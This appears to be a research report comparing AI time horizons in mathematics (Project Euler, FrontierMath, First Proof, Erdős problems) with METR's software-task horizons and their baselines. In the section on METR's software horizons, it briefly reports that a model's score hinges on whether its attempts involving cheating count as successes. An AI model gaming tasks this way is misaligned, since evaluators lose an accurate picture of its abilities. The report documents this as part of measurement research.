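The study began with a different question, prompted by a talk of the mathematician Timothy Gowers at a workshop in September 2025. He proposed that people and machines both find proofs by searching, but that machines' search time grows much faster as proofs get longer. If so, a machine could beat everyone on short problems and still fall far behind on long ones.

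A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a proof is a string of N symbols from an alphabet of A symbols. Blind search would have to check about A^N strings. A good searcher rules out most of them early, as if the proof had only pN symbols, with p well below 1. If people have p = 0.10 and machines have p = 0.15, the machine's search time is the human's to the power of 1.5, so a tenfold increase for people is a 32-fold increase for machines. In general,

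$$t_{\text{machine}} = a \cdot t_{\text{human}}^{\,b}$$

with b equal to the machine's p divided by the human's. Gowers's proposal implies that b is greater than 1.

Holmes and Schmitt measured a model's effort in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model generates. For each problem, they divided all the tokens a model used, including those in failed attempts, by its number of correct answers. They counted failed attempts because a model that guesses and is only occasionally right would otherwise look efficient, and because the median failed attempt used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the median successful one.

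The exponent was below 1 for 20 of the 25 configurations, the opposite of what Gowers's proposal implies. For GPT-5.4 it was 0.64, with an interval from 0.49 to 0.80. Under that fit, GPT-5.4 uses about 37,000 tokens per correct answer on a problem that takes humans 30 minutes and about 140,000 on one that takes them four hours, which is less than four times as many tokens for eight times the human time. The five exponents above 1 all belonged to wrapped models, and four of their intervals include 1.

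This test leaves out the problems that matter most for the proposal. Holmes and Schmitt included a problem only if the model solved it in at least half of its attempts. A problem that a model never solves has an infinite cost per correct answer, so it can't be included in the fit at any threshold. Lowering the threshold to 25% raised GPT-5.4's exponent to 0.75, and raising it to 75% lowered the exponent to 0.51. The exponent stays below 1 at all these thresholds, but it moves towards 1 as the fit includes harder problems.

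The fit also treats the human times as exact, but errors in them flatten the line and lower the exponent. A standard check is to assume that all the scatter comes from the human times, which means dividing the exponent by R². This gives 0.644/0.541 = 1.19 for GPT-5.4 and 1.28 for Claude Opus 4.6. The true exponents probably lie between the fitted and corrected values, because the token counts are noisy too. But the human times come from five self-selected people per problem, some of whom may have used AI, so an exponent of 1 or slightly more is hard to rule out.

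Holmes and Schmitt offer several explanations for the low exponents and label them all as speculation. Project Euler problems consist partly of programming, which models do much faster than people. In their example, a person thinks for 30 minutes and programs for two hours, while a model thinks for 45 minutes and programs for 15, so the model is slower at the mathematics but faster overall. Models may also waste effort on easy problems by checking their answers repeatedly. Suppose a model uses 20,000 tokens for checking on every problem, plus 1,000 tokens for each minute a person would need. A 10-minute problem then takes 30,000 tokens and a 100-minute problem takes 120,000. Token use grows only fourfold when human time grows tenfold, an exponent of 0.6, even though the useful work grows in proportion to human time. The evidence for such overchecking comes mostly from much easier tasks, so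 the size of the effect on Project Euler is unknown.

They also try to explain why models that scale so well on these problems still fail on the very hardest ones and had not, in their view, visibly sped up mathematical research. They suggest that reasoning deteriorates over very long attempts, that models lack the memory and working methods for projects lasting weeks, and that models know a huge number of standard techniques but may be poor at inventing new ones. Most Project Euler problems can be solved with some combination of standard techniques, whereas a research problem may require a new definition or theory before anyone can make progress.

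## FrontierMath and research problems

The best models of 2026 solve nearly every problem on contest papers, so measuring a longer horizon requires harder problems with known human solving times. Many harder problems exist, but most of their solving times are guesses by the people who wrote them, ranging from hours to years.

### FrontierMath's estimated times

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred unpublished problems that expert mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, with funding from OpenAI. Every problem has an answer that a program can check, often a whole number. Models can write and run Python code and use up to a million tokens on each problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suitable for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics.

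According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take several days. In an article by Research in Poland (2025), Bartosz Naskręcki, who helped write Tier 4, estimated that even a mathematician with a PhD would need at least a month just to devise an approach to one of its problems. If several days means three eight-hour days and a month means 160 working hours, Naskręcki's minimum is almost seven times Epoch AI's figure for the hardest problems. Part of the difference is that Epoch AI's figure is for a specialist in the relevant branch, while Naskręcki's is not necessarily for one.

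Both figures are judgements, and problem writers are not well placed to make them. The Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that people trying to write a hard problem end up writing one that is hard for them. A specialist may find the problem easy if the writer was working outside their own field.

### Forty people, four and a half hours

Epoch AI also tried to measure human performance directly. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes its 2025 competition at MIT for about forty exceptional undergraduates and subject experts. They formed eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could use the internet and write code, but not generative AI. Seven problems were accessible to strong undergraduates, and the other sixteen suited the experts taking part.

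Each team solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, with an average of 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium reasoning setting with one attempt per problem, solved five (22%), each of which at least one team also solved. The teams together solved eight problems (35%), but they had eight chances at each problem and the model had one.

These results imply that each correct answer took roughly five hours of work, since forty people worked for 4.5 hours each (180 hours) and produced about 35 correct answers. This is a kind of success-adjusted time, and it agrees with Epoch AI's "several hours" for a typical problem. If every problem is assumed to take five hours, o4-mini's 50% horizon is about 1.1 hours with a slope of 0.6 and 2.4 hours with a slope of 1.2. That is three to six times its 22-minute horizon on Project Euler, where the baseline used the five fastest solvers and excluded failed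 attempts.

Times varied very widely around the five-hour average, though. Survey respondents spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while 15 of the 23 problems were not solved by any team and so have no finite time. Participants also worked in teams, and none of the eight teams had experts in all four advanced subjects. A team with the right experts might have needed far less time.

The tiers are not a reliable substitute for solving times either. The competition had a larger share of Tier 3 problems than the full benchmark, so Epoch AI reweighted the scores to match the benchmark's mix, which raised the teams' average to about 30%. The same reweighting predicted that o4-mini would score about 37% on the full benchmark, but the model scored 19%. The competition's lower-tier problems were probably easier than those in the same tiers of the full benchmark, so assigning a single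 solving time to each tier would be wrong too.

### Tier 4 from 3 problems to 40

Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that the best Tier 4 score in July 2025 was 6.3%, by o4-mini. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 98%. Epoch AI keeps 41 Tier 4 problems private in the current version, so 98% matches 40 correct answers (97.6%).

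| Model | Tier 4 score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6.3% | 3 of 48 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 15 of 48 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 40 of 41, corrected set |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro that each solved six problems. The model solved four problems in both runs and four others in only one. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro later solved 15 problems, including four that no model had solved before.

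The last step in the table, from 38% to 98%, exaggerates the progress. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 43, two of them public. If none of those 19 problems was solvable in its old form, a perfect model would have scored about 60% before the correction. On the same assumption, GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 correct answers would be about 60% of the problems without errors.

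Errors in the problems may also explain an earlier ceiling. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that all models together had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and estimated that more runs would not take them past 70%. Some of the remaining problems were faulty, so this ceiling does not only reflect the limits of the models' ability.

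OpenAI's access to the benchmark is another possible source of error. The company has 28 of the original 48 private problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI holds back the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 25% on the problems OpenAI has and 55% on the ones it doesn't. Leaked solutions would produce the opposite pattern, so this is good evidence that they didn't inflate GPT-5.4 Pro's score, but it isn't good evidence about GPT-6 Astra.

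A score of 40 out of 41 shows that the model's horizon is longer than the typical Tier 4 problem, but not how much longer. The estimates in the table come from applying METR's total-score method to that result, treating all the problems as equally long.

| Assumed length of a Tier 4 problem | Horizon with β = 0.6 | Horizon with β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One day (8 hours) | 570 hours | 67 hours |
| One month (160 hours) | 11,300 hours | 1,350 hours |

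The largest of these figures is more than five years of full-time work and the smallest is less than two weeks. The data don't show which is right, because the curve's position depends on a single remaining failure and nobody has timed the problems. The assumed length cancels out of the growth rate. Going from 3 of 48 problems solved to 40 of 41 in fourteen months implies a doubling time of 1.3 months if β is 0.6 and 2.6 months if β is 1.2, but the corrections to the problem set inflate the growth.

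### First Proof

First Proof, a project run by four mathematicians, uses questions from its contributors' own research that they have answered but not published, so at least one person knows how long each question took to answer. In February 2026 the organisers released ten questions, each with a known proof of at most five pages, and gave anyone a week to try them before releasing the proofs. They didn't grade the answers or check how much help the AI systems had received, so the first batch has no success rate.

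*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter test on ten new questions, with human proofs of up to eight pages. The organisers ran four systems themselves and allowed each 24 hours. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were academic teams' programs, which call public models. Thirty experts refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them.

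For seven of the ten questions, at least one system produced a proof that referees found essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. The best single system solved six, according to *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026). No system made substantial progress on one question in metric geometry. The systems did best where the literature contained a similar result. For example, three of them solved a question in discrete geometry by adapting the proof of a problem that the question's author had already published. On a question about random differential equations, one system found a correct approach that differed from the human one and impressed the referees.

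These scores probably understate what the systems can do on research questions of this length. The organisers had tried every candidate question on several leading models with a 30-minute limit, and kept ten that none of them solved.

A score of six out of ten is close to the middle of the range, so the horizon estimate depends little on the slope β. If the ten questions took equally long, the best system's horizon would be 1.6 times that length with β at 0.6 and 1.3 times with β at 1.2. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, and with β at 0.6 the 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 10 times that length. Six out of ten is still a much better starting point than 40 out of 41.

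A time horizon estimate also needs a length for each problem. Abouzaid and colleagues asked each contributor to estimate their problem's difficulty before the test, for example by recording how long it had taken to solve.

Such a time would come from only one person, on a question that person had chosen. It may also include more work than the model had to do. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes Litt as writing that finding the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. The models received finished statements. If a contributor spent three weeks finding the right statement and one week proving it, the model did only the one-week task, and counting it as four weeks would overestimate the horizon.

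### Problems nobody has solved

Epoch AI's open problems are ones that people have not solved. Each solution must be a mathematical object or an algorithm that a program can check, such as a polynomial with a certain property. The January 2026 pilot had 14 problems, and by the end of July there were 50.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* reports contributors' guesses of how long the mathematician best able to solve each problem would have to work on it full time to have a 50% chance of success. This is almost the definition of a 50% horizon, applied to a person. The guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years (about 40 to 20,000 working hours, or nine doublings). The contributors stressed that their guesses might be no better than noise. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* roughly estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so no amount of time would be enough for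 those.

The years people have already spent on an open problem give at best a lower bound on the time needed to solve it. If someone works on a problem for three years and fails, we learn only that this person needs more than three years.

The number of years a problem has been open is also a poor measure of how much work went into it. Litt pointed out to Epoch AI that for many problems, only about ten people know what the words in the statement mean. For some constructions, the best known result comes from a simple search that someone ran on a laptop over a weekend. Litt first tried one problem in 2016 and solved it in 2024, but he wasn't working on it for most of that time, and his solution used a result that did not exist until 2023.

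The number of years a problem has been open can be a misleading measure of its length, as one problem from Epoch AI's pilot shows. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes a conjecture about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. Will Brian and Paul Larson published it in 2019 and could not prove it then or in several later attempts. An AI system solved it in 2026. According to *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, Epoch AI then gave the problem to other models four times each, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved it twice. If the problem counted as seven years long, this 50% success rate would suggest a horizon of seven years, but GPT-5.4's horizon on Project Euler is about four hours. Epoch AI later removed the problem because it judged the result not notable enough.

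To avoid obscure problems, Adamczewski and Bloom used 68 conjectures from Thomas Bloom's website, which collects the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom picked the ones he considered the most interesting and difficult of those still open. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Each attempt was limited to $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved five.

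| Erdős problem | What it asks | Successful attempts | Model's working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How large the numbers in a set must be if all its subsets have different sums | 2 of 4 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | Whether a network that is almost two-colourable can need infinitely many colours | 6 of 6 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | How many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set | 4 of 4 | 8 to 17 hours |
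| 548 | Whether a network with enough links must contain every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 | 20 hours |
| 571 | Which growth rates are possible for the number of links when one pattern is forbidden | 1 of 3 | 41 hours |

The working times are how long the model took, including writing the proof in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom don't estimate how long a specialist would have needed. The model took 27 hours on the first problem, which dates from 1931, but the 95 years since then are not an estimate of how long a person would need to solve it.

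The model solved problems 74 and 126 every time but failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 of the other conjectures. METR found a similar split on its software tasks, but the time humans took on those tasks predicted the average success rate. No such times exist for these conjectures, and a problem's age doesn't separate those the model can solve from those it can't.

### Litt's six-month limit

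Contest problems take minutes or hours, while mathematicians typically write one or two papers a year. Litt told Epoch AI in January 2026 that the main obstacle to AI doing high-quality mathematical research, as in any other work, was that models could not do long tasks, including anything that takes a person six months. He expected models to do good research mathematics once they could handle six-month software projects. He thought time was one ingredient of a new idea, because he usually has to live with a problem for months before he solves it, but he wasn't sure it was the only one.

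Results since then count against part of this view. In January, Litt judged the open problems that AI had solved to be about as hard as an easy or medium IMO problem. Adamczewski and Bloom list much stronger results from later in the year. In May, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous question about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions and said that he had found it with Claude Fable 5. Bloom had criticised the use of Erdős problems to measure AI progress, because many of the ones that AI had solved were obscure and easy, but he calls the solution of the unit distance problem and two others a watershed.

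Many specialists had worked on these problems for far longer than six months. If a six-month task means a stated problem that an expert could not solve in six months, models have now solved several. GPT-6 Astra took between 5 and 84 hours, rather than months, to reach the Erdős solutions. For problems of this kind, finding the right argument seems to matter more than working for a long time.

Research also involves choosing questions, making definitions and building theories. Litt named these as the signs of progress he was looking for. The Erdős test doesn't measure them because Bloom chose the problems and supplied the exact statements. It is still possible that models fail at this part of research because it takes months.

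It is also often hard to establish how humans and AI divided the work. Litt had singled out a problem about polynomials and M23, a finite group of symmetries, as one he would be very excited to see solved. He thought a very large, well-funded effort would solve it. In August 2026 a team solved it with AI, and one member said that the boundary between the human and AI reasoning was unclear. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* log first recorded it as solved by humans. In September, Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI.

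### What a new benchmark has to give up

In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Greg Burnham, a researcher there, argues that the usual design for a reasoning benchmark no longer works. In that design, the questions are only text, the answers are easy to grade, human experts need at most several hours, and those experts outperform AI. He says a new benchmark must drop at least one of these four features. Which features it drops affects whether one can calculate a time horizon.

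Tasks that involve pictures can be hard for models but quick for people. Burnham's colleagues laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models in which step of the instructions each part first appears. The top models got around 40% right, while people seem to finish the task in well under half an hour. A time horizon for such tasks would be easy to measure but would provide little evidence about mathematical ability.

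Using problems that take people longer keeps the time horizon meaningful but makes it expensive to measure. Timing five mathematicians on one month-long problem would take about 800 hours of expert work, and fitting a horizon curve requires dozens of problems. Burnham looks for longer tasks mainly in games and large software projects.

Burnham cites the official marking of AI proofs at the 2025 IMO as an example of giving up easy grading. First Proof does this for research questions, and used thirty referees for 39 solutions. People have already solved these questions, so there can be human solution times for them.

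A benchmark that drops the requirement that humans outperform AI ends up using open problems. A computer can easily check a Lean proof, so Epoch AI can run the Erdős set on every new model, but a problem that no human has solved has no human solving time and therefore no horizon. Measuring a mathematics horizon longer than a few hours therefore requires problems that people have already solved and timed, even though the most impressive results of 2026 are on previously unsolved problems.

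## Whether mathematics horizons exceed software horizons

Nobody has timed people on the hardest mathematics problems, so a comparison with software has to use contest problems and Project Euler. METR's 2025 comparison found that AI's horizons in mathematics were about equal to its horizons on agentic software tasks, which are programming jobs that take many steps with tools in a computer environment. In the 2026 figures, the same models have shorter 50% horizons on Project Euler than on software. Neither result supports the common claim that AI's horizons are much longer in mathematics.

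### METR's 2025 comparison

In its July 2025 study, METR used nearly the same method for mathematics, science questions and software, and horizons ranged from 50 to 200 minutes or more across all three. METR's own software tasks were in the middle of the group, with a horizon of about 100 minutes and a doubling time of about four months. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa, who made the comparison, described horizons in mathematics and software as fairly similar.

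This is a loose sense of "similar". If the software horizon is 100 minutes, a mathematics horizon of 50 or 200 minutes would still fall within the range.

The human times also came from different kinds of people, so even the software horizons don't share one human baseline. For competitive programming, Kwa used his own typical times from practising for job interviews, which were 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems. For the science questions, he averaged two experts' estimates. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repairs to open-source programs, came with estimates of how long an engineer who already knew the code would need, whereas the contractors who attempted METR's own tasks were unfamiliar with them.

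The large gap was with visual computer use, in which a model operates ordinary programs and websites. Horizons on two such benchmarks, OSWorld and WebArena, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those on software and reasoning. OSWorld reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of 550 failures examined. METR doubts that this explains the poor results on WebArena, where models can read a page's underlying code instead of looking at a picture of it. Mathematics horizons therefore far exceed those for visual computer use, but METR found no comparable lead over programming.

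### Failed attempts count in mathematics but not in software

METR divided human solving times by human success rates for MATH, AIME and OSWorld, but not for its own software tasks. It acknowledges that this may make the software horizons too short compared with the others.

If four of ten engineers repair a program in an hour each and the other six fail, METR's software method excludes the failures and rates the repair at 60 minutes. Its AIME method would divide 60 minutes by the success rate of 0.4 and rate the repair at 150 minutes. A model that completes half of all such repairs would have a horizon of one hour by the software method and two and a half hours by the AIME method.

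The adjustment has a similar effect on real results. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 13 correct answers out of 15 on the AIME exams of February 2025. The table shows the horizon estimates from METR's total-score method for that result, with and without the adjustment for failed attempts and with two assumed slopes.

| Human time for each AIME question | Horizon with β = 0.6 | Horizon with β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
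| Adjusted for failures, as METR does for AIME | 4 hours 48 minutes | 2 hours 18 minutes |
| Not adjusted, as METR does for software | 1 hour 40 minutes | 37 minutes |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in the same month, had the longest horizon on METR's software tasks at the time. METR estimates it at 60 minutes, with an interval from 32 to 106. With METR's adjustment and a slope of 0.6, the best mathematics horizon was almost five times the best software horizon. Without the adjustment, it was 1.7 times as long, which is within the margin of error for software. Without the adjustment and with the steeper slope, the mathematics horizon was shorter.

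METR could also treat mathematics and software alike by applying the adjustment to software instead of removing it from mathematics. If 30% of the contractors' attempts failed and every failure reflected real difficulty, the software times and horizons would rise by 43%. The true correction is probably smaller, because many of the contractors' failures had causes irrelevant to AI models. The mathematics adjustment is probably too large as well, because people make careless slips on the AIME. The missing software adjustment and the oversized mathematics adjustment both make mathematics look further ahead of software than it is.

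### METR's software horizons since 2025

The software figures have changed a lot since that comparison, partly because models improved and partly because METR changed its tasks and corrected its calculations. The original version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of about 50 minutes.

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and moved its tests to different evaluation software. Its time horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and its estimate for one 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The models had not changed, and METR attributes the shifts mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. The estimated doubling time also fell, from 109 to 89 days for the trend since 2024 and from 165 to 131 days for the trend since 2023. The estimate for the whole period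 since 2019 remained at about 196 days, but it still uses the old results for the three earliest models.

The new suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR has measured human times for only five of them, and the rest have estimates. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks in the whole suite rely on an expert's time estimate. A software horizon of 12 hours therefore depends, like the FrontierMath horizons, on estimates from people who mostly didn't do the tasks.

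After correcting its curve-fitting error in March 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. But METR's own checks show how easily that figure moves:

| Change to the calculation | Claude Opus 4.6's 50% software horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Leave out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Correct for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
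| Make both changes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Almost all of the drop from leaving out public tasks comes from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. METR suspects this reflects chance in a small sample rather than cheating, since Anthropic said it hadn't trained on the public tasks. To correct for noise, METR simulated extra errors in the human times, measured how much they lengthened the horizon, and extrapolated back to times with no errors. It warns readers not to rely on the exact results.

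In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR now labels any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol has a software horizon of 11.3 hours if METR counts attempts that involved cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. Software horizons for frontier models are now as uncertain as mathematics horizons estimated from near-perfect test scores.

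### The same models on Project Euler and software

Several models in the Project Euler study also have a METR software horizon, so the two horizons can be compared for the same model, which avoids differences between models. The software horizons of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 in this table predate the March correction.

| Model | Software, 50% | Project Euler, 50% | Software, 80% | Project Euler, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
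| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 0.56 hours | 32 minutes | 14 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.6 hours | 1.82 hours | 55 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.8 hours | 2.57 hours | 90 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 3.38 hours | 70 minutes | 76 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 4.28 hours | 54 minutes | 81 minutes |

All five models have a longer 50% horizon on software than on mathematics. GPT-5's is more than six times as long, at 214 minutes against 34. Even if the correction cut the software figure by 20%, its largest reduction for recent models, GPT-5's software horizon would still be five times as long. For GPT-5.4 the ratio is only 1.3.

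The Project Euler intervals are so wide that it is uncertain whether the mathematics or software horizon is longer for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Holmes and Schmitt give Opus 4.6 a range of 1.77 to 9.25 hours, which includes all three of METR's lower estimates for software. GPT-5.4's software horizon is also well inside its Project Euler range. GPT-5's software horizon is clearly longer than its mathematics horizon, because the software interval starts at 117 minutes, more than twice the upper end of the Project Euler interval.

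Part of GPT-5's gap comes from the set-up. METR runs models inside an agent program that lets them work through a task over many steps, while the Project Euler horizons in the table come from models without a wrapper. With the Euler Agent wrapper, GPT-5's horizon is 1.44 hours, which reduces the software lead from a factor of 6.4 to 2.5. However, METR's agents don't necessarily get the feedback on answers that Euler Agent gets.

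At 80% reliability, the software lead is small for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have longer horizons on Project Euler than on software. The pattern differs from the one at 50% because success falls more steeply with human time on Project Euler. Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons imply a slope of about 0.4 on software and 1.0 on Project Euler. On those curves, its 90% horizon would be about 18 minutes on software and 43 minutes on Project Euler. Neither study has enough tasks to measure a 90% horizon well, but the slopes imply that a model whose mathematics horizon is shorter than its software horizon at 50% reliability can have a longer one at 90%.

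The gap has also narrowed as models improved. The best software horizon grew from 60 minutes in February 2025 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every 100 days. Horizons on Project Euler doubled about every 75 days over almost the same period, or every 90 days if the weak first model is excluded. Over a year, doubling every 75 days gives 29-fold growth, and doubling every 100 days gives 12-fold growth.

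This difference may not last. By early 2025 the leading software models had passed the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, but the first two models to set records on Project Euler had horizons of about 5 and 22 minutes. If mathematics has such a stretch too, some of the faster growth came from crossing it. The best software horizons also grew quickly earlier, from about 4 minutes in early 2024 to 38 at the end of the year, and the 89-day doubling time includes that period.

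### Whose time sets the scale

The Project Euler horizons are based on the five fastest solvers of each problem, and METR's AIME horizons on a strong school contestant. METR's software times come from professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They are not familiar with the task in advance. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor and says its figures probably overestimate the time an expert would need in their everyday job.

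The software times come from capable people doing unfamiliar work, while the Project Euler times come from the best performers, who practise such problems for fun. A model equally able at both would therefore get a shorter horizon on Project Euler.

One way to correct for this is to include slower solvers on Project Euler. With the twenty fastest solvers, Opus 4.6's horizon rises from 3.38 to 8.41 hours, which is above its software horizon on private tasks but below METR's main estimate. With the fifty fastest, it rises to 37.5 hours, three times the main estimate. For the other two leading models, the mathematics horizon exceeds the software horizon with fewer solvers. GPT-5.4's horizon with ten solvers is 7.2 hours, compared with 5.7 on software, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's with twenty is 9.2 hours, compared with 5.8.

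These longer times include sleep and late starts, so they exaggerate the models' lead, and nobody has timed ordinary professionals on these problems.

Another option is to measure software horizons against faster programmers. In repairs to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. Dividing Opus 4.6's 12-hour software horizon by those factors gives 40 minutes to 2.4 hours in maintainer time, which is shorter than its 3.38 hours on Project Euler. The same adjustment also makes the software horizon shorter than the mathematics horizon for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

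This correction is too strong, because the maintainers knew the program they were repairing. Project Euler's fastest solvers know the kind of problem but have never seen the specific problem before. The closest equivalent in software would be an outstanding engineer working on unfamiliar code, and METR has no separate times for such engineers.

Whether OpenAI's o4-mini has a longer horizon in mathematics than in software depends heavily on the mathematics baseline. Its horizon on METR's original software suite was 1 hour 19 minutes. Its horizon was much shorter on Project Euler, at 22 minutes, and roughly equal or longer in the FrontierMath competition, at 1.1 to 2.4 hours.

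The table below collects the main estimates. The mathematics and software horizons are those of leading models at the time, except for o4-mini's on FrontierMath.

| Tasks | Whose time sets the scale | Date | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ladder, up to the IMO | top humans, from exam limits and judgement | July 2025 | about 100 minutes, with 5 of 6 problems solved | 2 to 6 months, depending on the dates |
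| MATH and mock AIME | strong school contestants past or present, with failures counted | July 2025 | 50 to 200 minutes or more | about 3 months on the mock AIME |
| FrontierMath competition | teams of students and experts, with failures counted | 2025 | 1.1 to 2.4 hours (o4-mini) | no estimate |
| Project Euler | the five fastest solvers | April 2026 | 4.3 hours (GPT-5.4) | about 75 days |
| Project Euler | the fifty fastest solvers, including time not worked | April 2026 | 107 hours (GPT-5.4) | no estimate |
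| METR's software tasks | skilled professionals new to the task, without failures | July 2025 | about 100 minutes | about 4 months |
| METR's software tasks | the same | March 2026 | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | 89 days since 2024, 131 since 2023 |
| Visual computer use | people who demonstrated the tasks | March 2025 | about 1 to 2.5 minutes | similar to software |

Mathematics horizons exceed software horizons when problem length is measured by how long strong school contestants take. In early 2025, they were 1.7 to 5 times as long using METR's usual slope, depending on whether failed attempts counted. When length is measured by the times of Project Euler's fastest solvers, mathematics horizons in 2025 and 2026 were shorter than software horizons by a factor of 1.3 to 6 at 50% reliability, and about equal at 80% for the strongest models.

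These gaps are no larger than the effect of changing the baseline. Choosing fifty Project Euler solvers instead of five lengthens Opus 4.6's mathematics horizon 11-fold, and choosing maintainers instead of contractors shortens software times by a factor of 5 to 18. The figures therefore don't establish which domain has the longer horizon for people of equal skill. They do suggest that any mathematics lead is much smaller than the 40- to 100-fold gap between software and visual computer use.

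The newest results might support a larger lead for mathematics, but there is no matching software figure. If each Tier 4 problem takes a specialist a day, GPT-6 Astra's score implies a horizon of at least 67 hours, far above the 16 hours at which METR's software suite stops being reliable.

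## Why contest mathematics may be easier for AI than software work

The choice of human baseline affects the size and even the direction of the measured gap between contest mathematics and software. Researchers have still offered several reasons why mathematics should be easier for AI. Most of these reasons also apply to some software work, so they explain differences between kinds of task better than a difference between the two subjects.

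### Answers that a program can check

AI developers train models on mathematics through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as training on tasks with checkable outcomes, such as mathematics problems, so it doesn't need human feedback. The model tries a problem many times, a program compares each answer with the correct one, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

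Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, give the details for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and answer i earns a reward r. Training strengthens or weakens that answer in proportion to its advantage A, which depends on the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If a model answers a training question 16 times and gets 4 right, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has a normalized advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 answers are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore needs problems that the model sometimes solves, and contests supply thousands of problems whose difficulty increases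 in small steps.

Jacob Hilton, who works on theoretical AI alignment, wrote *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* after the 2025 IMO. He bases the forecast on how easily mathematics can be checked automatically. A problem can have a unique correct answer, and a formal proof is either valid or invalid. In other domains with cheap automatic feedback, such as board games and video games, researchers needed relatively little effort to build AI that beats people. Hilton thinks automatic checking also drove much of AI's progress over four years from school problems to an IMO gold medal.

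However, he writes that, measured by time horizon, coding has advanced about as fast as mathematics, "or perhaps a little slower". His impression is that easily checked coding tasks drove this progress, with some transfer to other coding tasks.

Jason Wei (not the Alexander Wei of OpenAI's ladder) also groups some programming with mathematics. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, he proposes that AI is easier to train on a task when everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked. A contest problem with an answer key meets the first four conditions, and averaging over many problems makes up for the last. A coding problem with thorough tests meets the conditions equally well.

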